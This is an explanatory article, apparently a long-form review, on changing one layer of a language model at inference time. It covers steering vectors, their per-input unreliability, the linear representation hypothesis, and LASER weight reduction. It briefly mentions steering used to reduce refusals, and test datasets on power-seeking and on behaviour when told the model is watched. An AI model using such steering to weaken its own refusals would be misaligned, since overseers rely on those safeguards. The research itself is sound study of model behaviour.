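# Changing one layer of a language model at inference time: reliability and side effects compared with many-layer steering and fine-tuning

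## What it means to change one layer

A large language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It consists of a stack of layers that share the same design. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, Llama-2-7B has 32, and larger models have more. People who want a model to behave differently usually rewrite its instructions or train it further. A third option is to change what one layer does while the model runs, leaving the rest of the model as it was. This intervention may add a vector to the layer's activations (the numbers the model computes for a given input), alter the layer's weights (the numbers set by training), or run the layer a second time. It is attractive because it takes little compute and anyone who has the weights can switch it off. It is harder to determine how reliably it works and what else it changes in the output.

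### How a transformer produces a token

Current language models are nearly all transformers. For every token in the text, a transformer keeps one vector, the residual stream, written x below. At the start x holds the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for that token. Each layer then adds to x twice. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives a plain account of the two steps: the attention part draws on the current token and all earlier ones, while the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on the current token alone. In symbols, for one layer:

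$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

A real model also rescales the vector to a standard size before each part, a step called normalisation. After the last layer, the model normalises x once more and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per token in its vocabulary, which gives each token a score, or logit. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the model picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

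Each layer of a language model adds to the residual stream without overwriting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the residual stream at any depth equals the embedding plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. In a 32-layer model, the final residual stream is therefore the embedding plus 64 contributions, two from each layer.

That may partly explain why a model can lose a layer and keep working. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, but otherwise the altered models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. These are old models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

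### Two ways to sort interventions

Interventions differ in what they change (activations, weights, or the order in which layers run) and in how much of the model they change. The table gives an example for each combination.

| | One layer | Several layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | add a vector at layer 20 | add vectors at four neighbouring layers | add a vector at every layer |
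| Weights | fine-tune one layer, freeze the others | LoRA in a few chosen layers | full fine-tuning, or LoRA throughout |
| Order of execution | delete a layer, or run it twice | swap two neighbours | run the whole stack twice |

The top row is activation steering, which usually adds a steering vector v, multiplied by a steering strength α, to the residual stream: x ← x + αv. The vector v is most often a difference in means. Researchers run the model on texts that show the wanted behaviour and on texts that show the opposite, average each set's activations at the chosen layer, and subtract the second average from the first. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), which introduced the ActAdd method, uses only a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".

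The weights row lists the two standard kinds of further training. Full fine-tuning continues training on new examples and may change every weight in the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, each the product of two thin matrices. According to *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026), methods of this type cut the number of trained parameters by over 99 percent. The paper reduces the number further by applying LoRA to only a few layers. Prompting is not in the table because it changes only the input text.

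The top two rows differ less than they appear to. Many steps inside a layer have the form Wh + b, where h is the input, W a weight matrix and b a constant vector called the bias. *Why Steering Works* (2026) describes three interventions in these terms. A direct weight edit adds ΔW·h + Δb to the result, LoRA adds BA·h, where B and A are two thin matrices, and a steering vector adds only Δb. Steering therefore amounts to editing a bias, a point that *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also makes. The main difference is that a fixed vector adds the same thing whatever the input, whereas what the other two add depends on h. They also have far more parameters. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a direct edit has about 16.8 million, LoRA at rank 8 has 65,536, and a steering vector has 4,096. Steering is no longer equivalent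 to editing a bias when a method adds the vector at only some token positions, as ActAdd does, because a bias acts on all of them.

The word "global" causes more confusion because papers use it differently. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference-in-means vector global because every input gets the same shift, though it defines activation steering as changing a single layer's activations. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) calls a choice of layer global when it stays the same across inputs. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses the word only for changes such as full fine-tuning and calls steering local. None of these papers uses "global" to mean "at every layer", and a reader who assumes that meaning will misjudge what most steering experiments tested.

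Steering a single layer is the default. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) describes single-layer steering as traditional and steering at several or all layers as newer. *CircuitSteer* (2026) finds the same default among methods that take their vectors from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into interpretable features. Both papers describe common practice without counting studies, and the 2025 survey also cites a fair number of papers that steer many layers.

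It is more useful to compare methods by whether they change one layer or many, and by whether the change is trained, than to contrast local with global. A difference in means needs no optimisation, whereas methods such as ReFT, LoFiT and JoLA, which *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) groups together, fit the activation change to data by minimising an ordinary fine-tuning loss. Comparisons often mix the two distinctions. If an untrained vector at one layer loses to LoRA in every layer, we can't tell whether the training or the extra layers made the difference. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested trained and untrained methods at the same layer, layer 20 of two Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The trained methods tended to give a better balance of intended effect and side effects, meaning any change in output other than the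 one intended.

A vector trained alone at one layer can also differ from the vector trained at that layer as part of a many-layer set. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained vectors to imitate the effect of a prompt, either at one layer or at all layers together. The one-layer vector has to produce the whole effect, while the vectors in the all-layer set can each produce part of it. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with sycophancy as the target, the two kinds of training produced nearly perpendicular vectors at the same layer.

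### Why a one-layer change does not stay in one layer

Suppose a model has three layers and its residual stream has only two coordinates, the first for subject matter and the second for cheerfulness. Layers 2 and 3 each use attention to average the cheerfulness of the current token and all earlier tokens, add that average to the current token's cheerfulness, and do nothing else. Two tokens both leave layer 1 at (4, 0). Without steering, both stay at (4, 0). Now suppose we add the vector (0, 1) to the first token only, just after layer 1.

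| | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either token, no steering | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Token 1, steered | (4, 1) | (4, 2) | (4, 4) |
| Token 2, not steered itself | (4, 0) | (4, 0.5) | (4, 1.75) |

Layer 2 now receives (4, 1) instead of (4, 0), so its output changes, which changes the input to layer 3. The final shift in token 1 is 4, of which 1 comes from the added vector and 3 from the untouched layers.

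Token 2 changes because attention uses information from token 1. At each layer, the model computes a key for every token, which governs the token's weight in attention from later tokens, and a value, which is the information being weighted. It stores both to avoid recomputing them. The stored keys and values for token 1 at layers 2 and 3 come from altered inputs, and the model uses them to process token 2 even if the steering has stopped by then. In a real model, the altered keys would also shift the attention weights. Once the steering changes which token the model picks, that token is fed into the first layer, so even the layers below the steered one get a different input.

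In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) describe the same spread, upwards through later layers and forwards into later tokens. Most steering adds the vector again at every new token, and they argue that the effects then accumulate and make the result sensitive to the choice of layer and strength. The mechanism is real, although they describe it while arguing for a rival method, a single edit to the stored keys and values.

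Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, put the point in a formula. With h for the residual stream at the steered layer, LN for normalisation and W for the output matrix, the logits after steering are

$$y(\alpha) = \mathrm{LN}\big(h + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)\,W^{\top}$$

The term αv reaches the output unchanged because each later layer only adds to the residual stream. R(α) is the sum of all the other changes that steering causes in those layers, which is (0, 3) in the toy example. The toy example leaves out normalisation, which in a real transformer keeps R(α) bounded however large α becomes. At extreme strengths, αv is therefore much larger than everything else, and the logits depend on the vector alone, regardless of the prompt.

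At ordinary strengths, the later layers can enlarge a change considerably. *One Model, Many Minds* (2026) measured the angle between the last token's vector with and without steering, and found about 12° at the steered layer and over 40° at the final one. (In the toy example, the angle grows from 14° to 45°.) The later layers also alter the change as it passes through them. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate vector for each layer and got similar performance from different layers, but an early vector does not seem to turn into the later one as it moves up. The shift it caused at a later layer was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained for that layer.

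### What counts as reliable

Ostermann and colleagues call an adaptation method reliable if behaviour stays stable under repeated trials, varied inputs and shifted conditions within a domain. This definition is a reasonable start, but a useless method could also meet it. Four questions make the idea of reliability testable.

To test whether steering has a positive effect on average, Gadgil and colleagues use a measure from earlier work. They vary the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5, record how strongly the model prefers the wanted answer to the unwanted one, and fit a line. A positive slope means that increasing the strength produces more of the behaviour.

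A steering vector can raise the average score while lowering the score on some inputs. For example, if scores rise by two points on 70 inputs in 100 and fall by one point on the other 30, the average still rises by 1.1 points. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) notes that vectors do fail this way on a minority of inputs, which are called anti-steerable.

To test whether the effect carries over to new prompts, Yang and colleagues take vectors built for English and measure how much of the gain remains in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. A steering vector is a set of coordinates in one model's residual stream and normally has no meaning in another's, so for new models the method has to carry over instead, including the rule for picking the layer.

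Researchers usually choose the layer with a layer sweep, trying the same intervention at each layer and keeping the best. They often sweep the strength too. The winning score overstates how well the chosen setting works. If 32 layers were equally good and each measured score carried independent noise with a standard deviation of two points, the best would look about four points better than it is. Neighbouring layers behave alike, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Scoring the chosen setting again on fresh inputs corrects for this. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on the full set of English evaluation prompts and acknowledge that this may make their results somewhat optimistic.

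### The case for one layer, as four premises

Gadgil and colleagues give practical reasons for steering at one layer: it takes less computation, leaves fewer settings to tune, and avoids interactions between changes at different depths. Those are reasons to try it first. To prefer it, one has to believe something like this:

1. A behaviour or fault can be moved from one layer.
2. That layer can be found at reasonable cost.
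3. The gain comes close to that of changing more of the model.
4. A smaller change does less damage.

The first premise requires only that a change at the layer affects whatever produces the behaviour, even if that is in another layer. This is plausible because the change spreads through later layers. With ActAdd, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL made the model write about weddings more than 90 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent without it. But weddings are an easy target, and a fault in reasoning might be harder to change this way.

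*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) observes that the right layer to steer is rarely known in advance and depends heavily on the concept. A test at one fixed layer can therefore make steering look unreliable when a strong intervention exists a few layers away. This excuses some poor results, but it also means that evaluations of the method should include the effort of finding the layer.

Experiments that change weights give the third premise some support. *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026) fine-tuned each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B separately, with the others frozen. Layer 6 gave the best results on two of three tasks and tied for best with six other layers on the third. But the training was zeroth-order, which estimates gradients from forward passes alone, and the paper reports that layers differ much less under ordinary gradient training. How close training one layer comes to training the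 whole model may therefore depend on the training method. The evidence from CircuitSteer is mixed, since simple many-layer steering wrecked fluency in its experiments, while a one-layer difference-in-means vector failed to reduce refusals.

The fourth premise is the most intuitive, and I would not take it for granted.

 

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) argues for smaller interventions by adjusting only the most relevant dimensions of an activation, on the principle of "steering less to achieve more". But the number of parameters or layers changed is a poor measure of how much the output changes, because later layers can amplify a small change. Yang and colleagues also found that the intended effect and the side effects generally rise together as steering strength increases. If a one-layer vector needs more strength to match the effect of a many-layer change, it may no longer cause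 less damage. A fair test has to compare the two at strengths that produce the same intended effect.

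## Adding a vector at one layer: average effect and failures on single inputs

The simplest one-layer intervention adds a difference-in-means vector, which needs no training. For many behaviours this has the intended effect on average, and early papers reported little beyond that average. Since 2024 researchers have also measured the effect on individual inputs, where it is much less consistent.

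### The recipe

Let b₁, b₂, … be the residual stream at one layer and one token for n texts that show the wanted behaviour (set B), and a₁, a₂, … the same for n texts that show its opposite (set A). The difference in means and the steering step are then

$$v = \mathrm{mean}(b) - \mathrm{mean}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} b_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \alpha v$$

If the texts come in pairs, v is also the average of the individual differences bᵢ − aᵢ, which matters further on.

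Most reliability studies test one version of this recipe, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023. CAA makes its pairs from multiple-choice questions. For example, a question in a dataset about short-sightedness offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The model reads the question once with the letter of the impatient answer filled in and once with that of the patient answer, and the researcher records the activation at the letter each time. The two texts differ in a single token, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what they share.

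Researchers usually choose the layer by sweeping over layers on held-out examples. The strength α has a natural scale when the vector is a difference in means, because adding the vector at α = 1 moves the average of set A exactly onto the average of set B. Most experiments therefore keep α within a small multiple of 1, and much larger values tend to make the output less fluent.

### What happens on single inputs

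In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on each input separately. They applied CAA to Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets, most of them made up of model-written questions about personality, politics, ethics and traits such as power-seeking. They used 40 percent of the questions in each dataset to build the vector, 10 percent to choose settings and 50 percent to test. The best layer in their layer sweep was much the same for most datasets, so they used layer 13 for Llama and layer 21 for Qwen throughout.

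Their score for an answer is a difference of logits:

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(\text{wanted answer}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{unwanted answer})$$

They computed m at seven strengths. Steerability is the slope of m against strength, and an input with a negative slope is anti-steerable. Gadgil and colleagues later used the same measure of steerability.

For all 40 behaviours, the slopes varied widely across inputs, and some were negative. On many of the hard datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. A vector with no systematic effect would push roughly half the inputs each way by chance, so on some of these datasets the vector may have failed to capture the behaviour. But Tan and colleagues also found datasets where the inputs form two clusters, one of which moves the wrong way. On those datasets the vector has a systematic effect, but its direction depends on the input.

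A poor choice of layer for the whole dataset doesn't explain the failures. Tan and colleagues repeated the layer sweep on their worst datasets, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. This result doesn't show whether choosing a layer for each input would help.

Part of the explanation is the form of the wanted answer, which is sometimes option A and sometimes option B, and in many datasets sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No". Tan and colleagues found that the vector often worked much better for one answer in a pair than for the other. Steering was stronger towards B on a dataset about accepting neutral changes to one's goals, and towards A on a dataset about self-awareness. "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No", though this also varied by dataset.

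An invented example with 100 prompts shows how an average can hide this. The wanted answer is B for 50 prompts and A for the other 50. The shifts are changes in m at strength 1.

| Wanted answer | Prompts | Move the right way | Move the wrong way | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50 | 45, by +2 each | 5, by −1 each | +1.7 |
| A | 50 | 15, by +1 each | 35, by −1 each | −0.4 |
| Both | 100 | 60 | 40 | +0.65 |

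The sum of the shifts is 90 − 5 + 15 − 35 = 65, so the mean is +0.65, and the vector would look like a success in a paper that reported only the mean. But 40 of the 100 prompts shifted in the wrong direction. If the model was undecided between the two answers on one of these 40, the probability of the wanted answer fell from 50 to 27 percent. If the shifts grow in proportion to the strength α, doubling α doubles the mean to +1.3 but also doubles the wrong-direction shifts on the same 40 prompts.

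How much steering changes m depends on the answer letter. This bias differs from language models' known preference for certain letters, which raises m on some prompts and lowers it on others before any steering, and which researchers can correct for. Tan and colleagues balanced the letters when they built the vectors, so a fixed "B minus A" component should have cancelled in the average. The bias remained, which suggests that the model's response to the vector depends on how the question is laid out. On many datasets, letters and Yes/No left most of the variation between inputs unexplained.

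Tan and colleagues then built a vector under a plain system prompt and applied it under prompts with an added line telling the model to have the trait or not to have it, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." Steering mostly worked well on the same datasets under the plain and altered prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but its average effect was smaller under the altered ones. Vectors carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This correlation was weak, but it is a concern because people mostly steer a model to get behaviour that it does not normally show.

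The same datasets also tended to steer well in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. A smaller check that added Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B gave high correlations for every pair of models. These models are older and the check concerns average effects, so we can't infer from it how many inputs go wrong in a larger or newer model. But the high correlations make it unlikely that the hard datasets are hard only because of a quirk of Llama-2.

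### Why some behaviours steer better than others

If the dataset matters that much, better training texts might fix the problem. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 datasets of the same kind and again steering Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13. They made texts show the wanted behaviour by filling in the answer, putting an instruction before the question, or putting five worked examples before it. These methods, alone and in combination, gave seven prompt types. For each dataset and prompt type, the researchers built a vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others at strength 1, counting an input as anti-steerable if m fell.

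All seven types had a positive effect when averaged over the datasets, and none was clearly best. About a third of all inputs moved the wrong way, ranging from 3 percent on the easiest dataset to 50 percent on the hardest. The test questions always had the same plain format, which may have favoured vectors trained on that format, but any such advantage was too small to stand out.

Vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Braun (2025) extends the same experiments in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Largely the same datasets were easy to steer across prompt types, but which inputs were easy to steer varied much more. For vectors built from five worked examples, the effect on single inputs correlated negatively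 with that of many other types. Whether an input is anti-steerable therefore depends on the vector as well as the input. A prompt that one vector pushes the wrong way may respond well to another vector for the same behaviour, and the average effect doesn't show which vector that will be.

Both works then look for signs of success in the activations from which the vector is built, and they find two.

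Each pair of training texts gives a difference bᵢ − aᵢ, and v is the average of these differences. The more closely the differences agree in direction, the more v resembles each of them. Braun and colleagues measure this agreement by the cosine similarity between each difference and v. Datasets with higher similarity had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

Differences that point in scattered directions also partly cancel, which makes their average, v, short. In the thesis, a typical single difference was about twice as long as v on the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long on the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosine similarities with v of about 0.5 and below 0.25, respectively. So even on the most steerable datasets, a typical difference points well away from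 v. The lengths of the differences varied by about the same proportion on the most and least steerable datasets, so a badly chosen steering strength is probably not the main problem.

The other sign is how well the positive and negative activations separate along v. To measure it, one projects every recorded activation onto the line through the two averages and computes the discriminability index

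$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the projected positive and negative activations and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. Suppose the means lie at +1 and −1. If both standard deviations are 0.4, d′ is 5, and with bell-shaped distributions a cut halfway between the means would misplace fewer than 1 percent of the activations. If both are 2, d′ is 1 and the same cut would misplace about 31 percent. In the second case, the position of an activation along v says little about which behaviour the text showed, so moving it along v is unlikely to change the behaviour reliably. Datasets with a higher d′ did steer better, both in average effect and in the share of anti-steerable inputs.

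In the thesis, two standard classifiers found directions along which the positive and negative activations hardly overlapped, even on datasets where they overlapped heavily along v. This is weaker evidence for a better steering direction at the same layer than it looks, because Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each and then plotted the same activations. With fewer points than coordinates, a flat boundary can almost always separate any two groups, whatever they stand for. The more informative result is that the datasets that were hard to steer also had lower d′ along the classifiers' directions.

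Braun argues that the failures occur because a fixed vector is too simple for some behaviours. Turning an activation for "patient" into one for "impatient" may require a different shift for each input, which a constant shift can only approximate. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* tests an alternative in a toy classification problem, adding a vector that depends linearly on the input's own activations. This worked better than a fixed vector when the task required a more complex change, but it needed more data on easy tasks. Braun's explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational, as Braun acknowledges. Agreement and separation may both result from something else that makes a behaviour easy to steer.

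### Other methods and many more models

The studies so far focus on one method and a few models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three published methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of these methods intervene at one layer.

- A function vector condenses a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, into a single vector. The researcher gives the model prompts with ten solved examples, averages the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for the task, and sums those averages. The heads can sit in many layers, but the sum goes into the residual stream at one layer.
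- A task vector is the residual stream at one layer after the model has read a prompt with solved examples. It replaces the residual stream at the same layer when the model reads a new question without examples.
- DoLa changes no activations. It compares the token probabilities implied by an earlier layer with those of the last layer, and favours tokens whose probability has risen in between. The aim is more factual output.

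Da Silva and colleagues tested function and task vectors on 11 word-pair tasks, including past tenses, capital cities and translation to and from English. They tried every layer and used the best one. The table gives the percentage of model-task combinations in which the model, with the vector and no examples in the prompt, reached a given fraction of its accuracy with five solved examples instead.

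| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90 percent | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

These figures are biased in the methods' favor. For function vectors, "best settings" means the settings that scored highest across all layers, eight strengths and up to eight head counts, on only 50 test questions per task. Even so, function vectors came within 10 percent of the five-example score in only about half of the cases.

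The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found a steady best layer, probably because their datasets all use the same multiple-choice format, whereas translating a word and recalling a capital may draw on different parts of the model. Task vectors often worked very well at their best layer but poorly on average across layers, so choosing the right layer matters. They worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. The researchers found nothing in the models' architecture to explain the other differences.

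DoLa fared worse when Da Silva and colleagues ran it on ten models. The original paper had tested it only on the first Llama family and had skipped a normalisation step, which inflated the gains. With the step restored, DoLa still raised Llama 7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 26 to 32 percent. Of the other nine models, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse. DoLa relies on the correct answer becoming gradually more probable relative to the wrong ones across layers. In the models where it failed, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tended to rise sharply at the same layer, so comparing with an earlier layer helped little.

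### Whether a direction has one meaning

Much of the appeal of steering comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each high-level concept as a direction in its activations. On this view, adding more of a direction should strengthen the concept, and adding two directions should produce both concepts. For example, a vector that makes a model more honest at strength 1 should make it even more honest at strength 2, and adding a vector for brevity should also make its answers shorter.

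Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed counterexamples to both expectations. He used gradient descent to train a single vector v that steers a model towards four different tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. The task depends only on the strength, so α₁ produces only the first behaviour, α₂ only the second, and so on. In another experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task, but their sum steers for a third task unrelated to either.

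In the formula of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, adding a vector v with strength α changes the final residual stream by αv plus R(α), the later layers' response. Because those layers contain non-linear steps, R(α) can change direction as α grows, so a larger strength can produce a different change rather than more of the same one. The vector's effect also depends on whatever else is in the residual stream, including other steering vectors.

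One objection is that these vectors are artificial, since Hewitt trained them to behave oddly, whereas a difference in means comes from the model's ordinary activations. He replies that an average of activations in thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, that trained vectors steer better in practice, and that anyone who wants to exclude his examples should define "natural" in a way that does so. It is fair to ask critics for that definition, but the objection keeps some force because his examples show only that a direction need not have one meaning. They don't show how often a difference in means changes its meaning at the strengths people use, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly.

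Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tests whether vectors from ordinary steering methods encode the concepts they are used to steer. If they do, a sparse autoencoder should find the matching feature in each vector. Across 950 concepts, four methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, the matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4 percent of cases, which was no better than chance. This could be partly due to the autoencoder, whose features are only approximations. Still, the result makes it risky to infer that a vector is the model's representation of a concept just because steering with it works.

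This matters less to someone who only wants to change the output than to someone who wants to understand the model, because a vector can be useful without meaning anything in particular. But it limits what a test can establish. A vector that works at strength 1 may not work at strength 3, and two vectors that work separately need a new test when used together. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 overview by people involved in both reliability studies, had already urged researchers to look beyond linear methods.

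### When steering is consistent, and how to check in advance

Someone who wants to steer a model usually has one behaviour in mind, so a poor average over 40 datasets may not matter to them. On the easiest dataset of Braun and colleagues, only 3 percent of inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that they moved in the wrong direction. The share was between 9.5 and 22.5 percent over the six easiest datasets, depending on the prompt type, and about half over the six hardest. Steering vectors also made models comply better with instructions about format, length and the inclusion of particular words in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, by Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues. They computed the vectors by subtracting activations on prompts without an instruction from activations on the same prompts with it.

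Researchers can use the two geometric signs, cosine similarity and d′, to judge whether a behaviour is worth trying to steer before they steer anything. Both are computed from the activations already needed to build the vector. In the thesis, 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector on most datasets, and vectors for easily steered behaviours became stable with fewer. If the cosine similarities and d′ are both low, a researcher can drop the behaviour or look for another method.

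High agreement among the training differences is a good sign only relative to other behaviours measured in the same way. The correlations come from comparing datasets with a single prompt type, in which only the answer is filled in. Adding an instruction or worked examples before the questions made the differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better. This is probably because the same text is added before every question, so each difference contains the same contrast between two instructions, even if that contrast has little to do with the behaviour. There is also no established threshold for enough agreement, and the evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model.

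Testing the vector directly on held-out prompts takes little more work and gives a better answer. If none of 100 randomly chosen prompts moves the wrong way, the true share of anti-steerable inputs is probably below 3 percent, at that strength and for prompts of that kind. The test should also measure the behaviour that matters. Multiple-choice answers are convenient, and Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such answers generally tracked free-form output, but that may not hold for every trait. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same steering to four open-weight models while the models filled in questionnaires about risk and performed risk-taking tasks. The directions that changed the questionnaire answers were largely separate from those that changed behaviour in the tasks, so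 a vector that makes a model describe itself as cautious may leave its choices as risky as before.

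## Altering one layer's weights or running it twice

Editing a layer's weights or running the layer twice produces a change that depends on the input, unlike adding a fixed steering vector. Some weight edits are narrow repairs. ROME rewrites a single fact in one MLP, and another edit can stop a small model from repeating itself endlessly. Other researchers have tried to make a model better at a whole task without training it.

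### LASER: removing most of one weight matrix

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced layer-selective rank reduction, or LASER. It replaces one weight matrix in one layer with a simpler matrix. The method rests on the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of components:

$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots + \sigma_r u_r v_r^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r > 0$$

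Each component measures how far the input points along the direction vᵢ, multiplies the result by the singular value σᵢ, and outputs that amount of the direction uᵢ. Keeping only the first k components gives the closest approximation to W possible with k components. If a matrix has singular values 5, 3, 0.5 and 0.2, an input of length 1 can produce an output of length up to 5, but dropping the last two components changes the output by at most 0.5.

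Engineers usually drop small components to save memory and accept a slight loss of accuracy. LASER drops them in the hope that accuracy will rise. The procedure is a search:

1. Choose a layer, one matrix in it, and the fraction of components to keep.
2. Replace the matrix and measure accuracy on a fifth of the task's examples.
3. Try all the other combinations in the same way and keep the best.
4. Measure the winner's accuracy on the remaining four fifths.

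In most experiments, Sharma and colleagues tried edits only to the two MLP matrices in each layer, using seven fractions from 90 percent down to 1 percent. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, that makes 392 settings. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after the best edit. Layers count from 0, so GPT-J's last layer is 27 and Llama-2's is 31.

| Task | GPT-J | Layer edited | Llama-2-7B | Layer edited |
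|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | 13.1 → 24.0 | 27 | 35.6 → 37.6 | 28 |
| WikidataQA (facts) | 51.8 → 65.9 | 27 | 59.5 → 62.0 | 27 |
| HotpotQA (harder open questions) | 19.6 → 19.5 | 27 | 16.5 → 17.2 | 27 |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | 50.2 → 56.2 | 24 | 59.3 → 64.5 | 30 |
| TruthfulQA (as true or false) | 54.9 → 55.6 | 7 | 50.5 → 56.2 | 30 |
| Epistemic reasoning (two labels) | 37.1 → 38.3 | 26 | 44.8 → 63.4 | 28 |
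| Gender from a biography | 70.9 → 97.5 | 14 | 75.5 → 88.4 | 24 |
| Profession from a biography | 75.6 → 82.1 | 18 | 85.0 → 86.7 | 30 |

Adding a third model, RoBERTa, brings the total to 24 combinations of model and task. Accuracy rose in 22 of them, and the median gain was 3.7 points. The researchers scored each winner on examples they hadn't used to choose it, so the search doesn't inflate these figures.

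The best layer differs by task. In Llama-2 it is always in the last quarter of the model, but in GPT-J it ranges from layer 7 to layer 27, and in RoBERTa from the first to the tenth of 12 layers. The best amount to remove also varies and is often extreme. On CounterFact, GPT-J did best when one matrix kept only 1 percent of its components. Each new task therefore needs its own search, using labelled examples.

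Sharma and colleagues also searched for a combination of edits in several layers of GPT-J, which raised accuracy on CounterFact from 24.0 percent with a single edit to 29.2 percent. A single edit did little harm to GPT-J's general text prediction. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 4.8 to at most 5.0.

### Why removing weights can help

GPT-J's mistakes before the edit may help explain why it answers better with most of a matrix removed. On the questions it got right only after the edit, it had mostly answered with common words such as "the" and "of". When Sharma and colleagues did the reverse of LASER, keeping the small components and dropping the large ones, the model produced either common words or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. The facts that LASER recovered also tended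 to be rare in GPT-J's training data.

Chen, Bruna and Bietti give a more specific explanation in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024). MLPs tend to learn simple word associations, such as "the" after "in", while attention learns to use the rest of the text. Given the prompt "Madrid is located in", Pythia-1B gave "the" a probability of 50 percent and "Spain" 8 percent. After LASER, "the" fell to 3 percent and "Spain" rose to 30 percent.

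The researchers reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer trained from scratch. In its training texts, a trigger token was followed half the time by a token that the model could infer from earlier in the text, and half the time by the same meaningless token. The trained model predicted the meaningless token with a probability of about 50 percent, matching its frequency in the training texts. When they deleted the second layer's MLP, the probability of the inferable token rose to about 98 percent. That MLP had stored the association between the trigger and the meaningless token, while the attention part had learned to ignore that token.

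On this account, LASER weakens a word association that competes with an answer the model could already have given, rather than adding knowledge or reasoning ability. It should then help most where a common word counts as a wrong answer. CounterFact fits this prediction. GPT-J had to give the answer as its next token and gained 10.9 points. Llama-2 could write up to ten tokens, so an initial "the" did no harm, and it gained 2.0. But GPT-J also had ten tokens on WikidataQA and gained 14.1 points, so the scoring rule alone can't explain the differences in gains.

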